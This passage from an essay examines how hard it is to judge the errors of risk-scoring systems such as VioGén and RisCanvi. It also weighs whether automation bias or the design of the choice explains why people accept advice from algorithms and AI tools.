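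The largest difference is how easily people can recognize an error. A reader can look up a citation and find that the case does not exist, and a programmer can run a test and see it fail. A risk score estimates a probability, so a single outcome can't prove it wrong. According to The Star, about 8% of women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk later reported further harm, as did 14% of those it rated at low risk. If every woman in a group has an 8% chance of being attacked again, about 8 in 100 will be, even if every score is accurate.

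Deaths are also hard to interpret. Current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom the program had assessed since 2007. The Star reports that in a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women (56%) had scores of negligible or low risk. According to Eticas, those two levels covered 87% to 94% of active cases between 2015 and 2021. Women with these scores were therefore underrepresented among those killed, which suggests that the scores contained some information about danger. This comparison does not show whether an attentive officer could have recognized which low scores to raise.

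Many women with high or extreme risk scores are not attacked again, but Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, notes that this is probably due in part to the protection they receive. If police guard a woman and she is not attacked again, the score may have been too high or the protection may have worked. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly withholding protection from some women, but that would be unethical.

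The error rate of a score also depends on which levels count as a warning. An official evaluation of RisCanvi in 2014 counted both medium and high risk, and found that 77% of the prisoners who reoffended had been rated at one of these levels. AlgorithmWatch and Pascual both present the 77% as the share of flagged prisoners who reoffended, but that can't be right if 82% of the predictions of reoffending were wrong, as AlgorithmWatch also reports.

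A later audit, Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), counted only high risk as a warning. By that standard, the full version of RisCanvi identified 28% of those who committed a new violent offense. The two studies used different data, but much of the gap probably comes from how they treated the medium level. Staff who left a "medium" score unchanged could be counted as accepting a correct warning under the first standard and an error under the second.

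The audit's reoffending data cover people released in 2015 and run until 2020. Staff who accepted the scores make many more decisions before such results are available to learn from. Doctors face a similar difficulty with alerts, which they see one patient at a time. Sánchez notes that this gives them no good way to judge a program's accuracy across a whole population.

### Automation bias or the design of the choice

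The first reason to suspect a common cause is that wrong advice led people to make more errors on tasks they were trained to do, even with the evidence in front of them. Radiologists gave many more incorrect ratings when a supposed AI suggested them, and doctors given altered ChatGPT advice reasoned less accurately than those given the original advice. Automation bias describes both results well.

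The cause may not be specific to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. People may give too much weight to advice from a source they consider competent. If so, we would expect similar errors with a risk score, a chatbot and a senior colleague.

The opposing view is that acceptance depends more on how a system presents a choice than on the technology. VioGén's risk level stands unless an officer changes it, and Claude Code's permission prompts stop the work until the user answers. In both cases, agreeing is the easiest way to proceed, and acceptance is at least 95%. Users can easily ignore code completions, and acceptance is about 30%. Language models write both the completions and the commands in permission prompts, so the technology can't explain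 the difference in those two rates.

This argument is convincing for acceptance rates, but those rates are weak evidence for or against automation bias. Better evidence comes from studies in which researchers know which recommendations were wrong.

Those studies' findings differ on how strong automation bias is. Allegheny County's workers overrode 43% of mistaken "mandatory" labels, even though the label called for an investigation and a rule made it harder to refuse. If automation bias were equally strong everywhere, these workers should have done worse than the radiologists, who could choose another category without asking anyone.

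De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the type of task may matter. Most research on automation bias concerns questions whose answer people could know at the time, such as a diagnosis, while algorithm aversion has mainly appeared in forecasts of what people will do. The hotline workers' behavior fits this distinction, but VioGén and RisCanvi also make forecasts, and staff rarely change them.

Access to independent evidence may be a better explanation. The hotline workers could check the score against the call and against records that the fault had not affected. The radiologists had to rely mainly on their own reading of an image, which a suggested category can influence. Liu, Han and colleagues report that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, which fits both results.

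People can still miss errors that are easy to check if they never check. A lawyer can look up a citation in minutes, yet courts have recorded many filings that cite invented cases. The hotline workers learned about each family as part of handling the call, but a lawyer can file a finished draft without opening any of the cases it cites.
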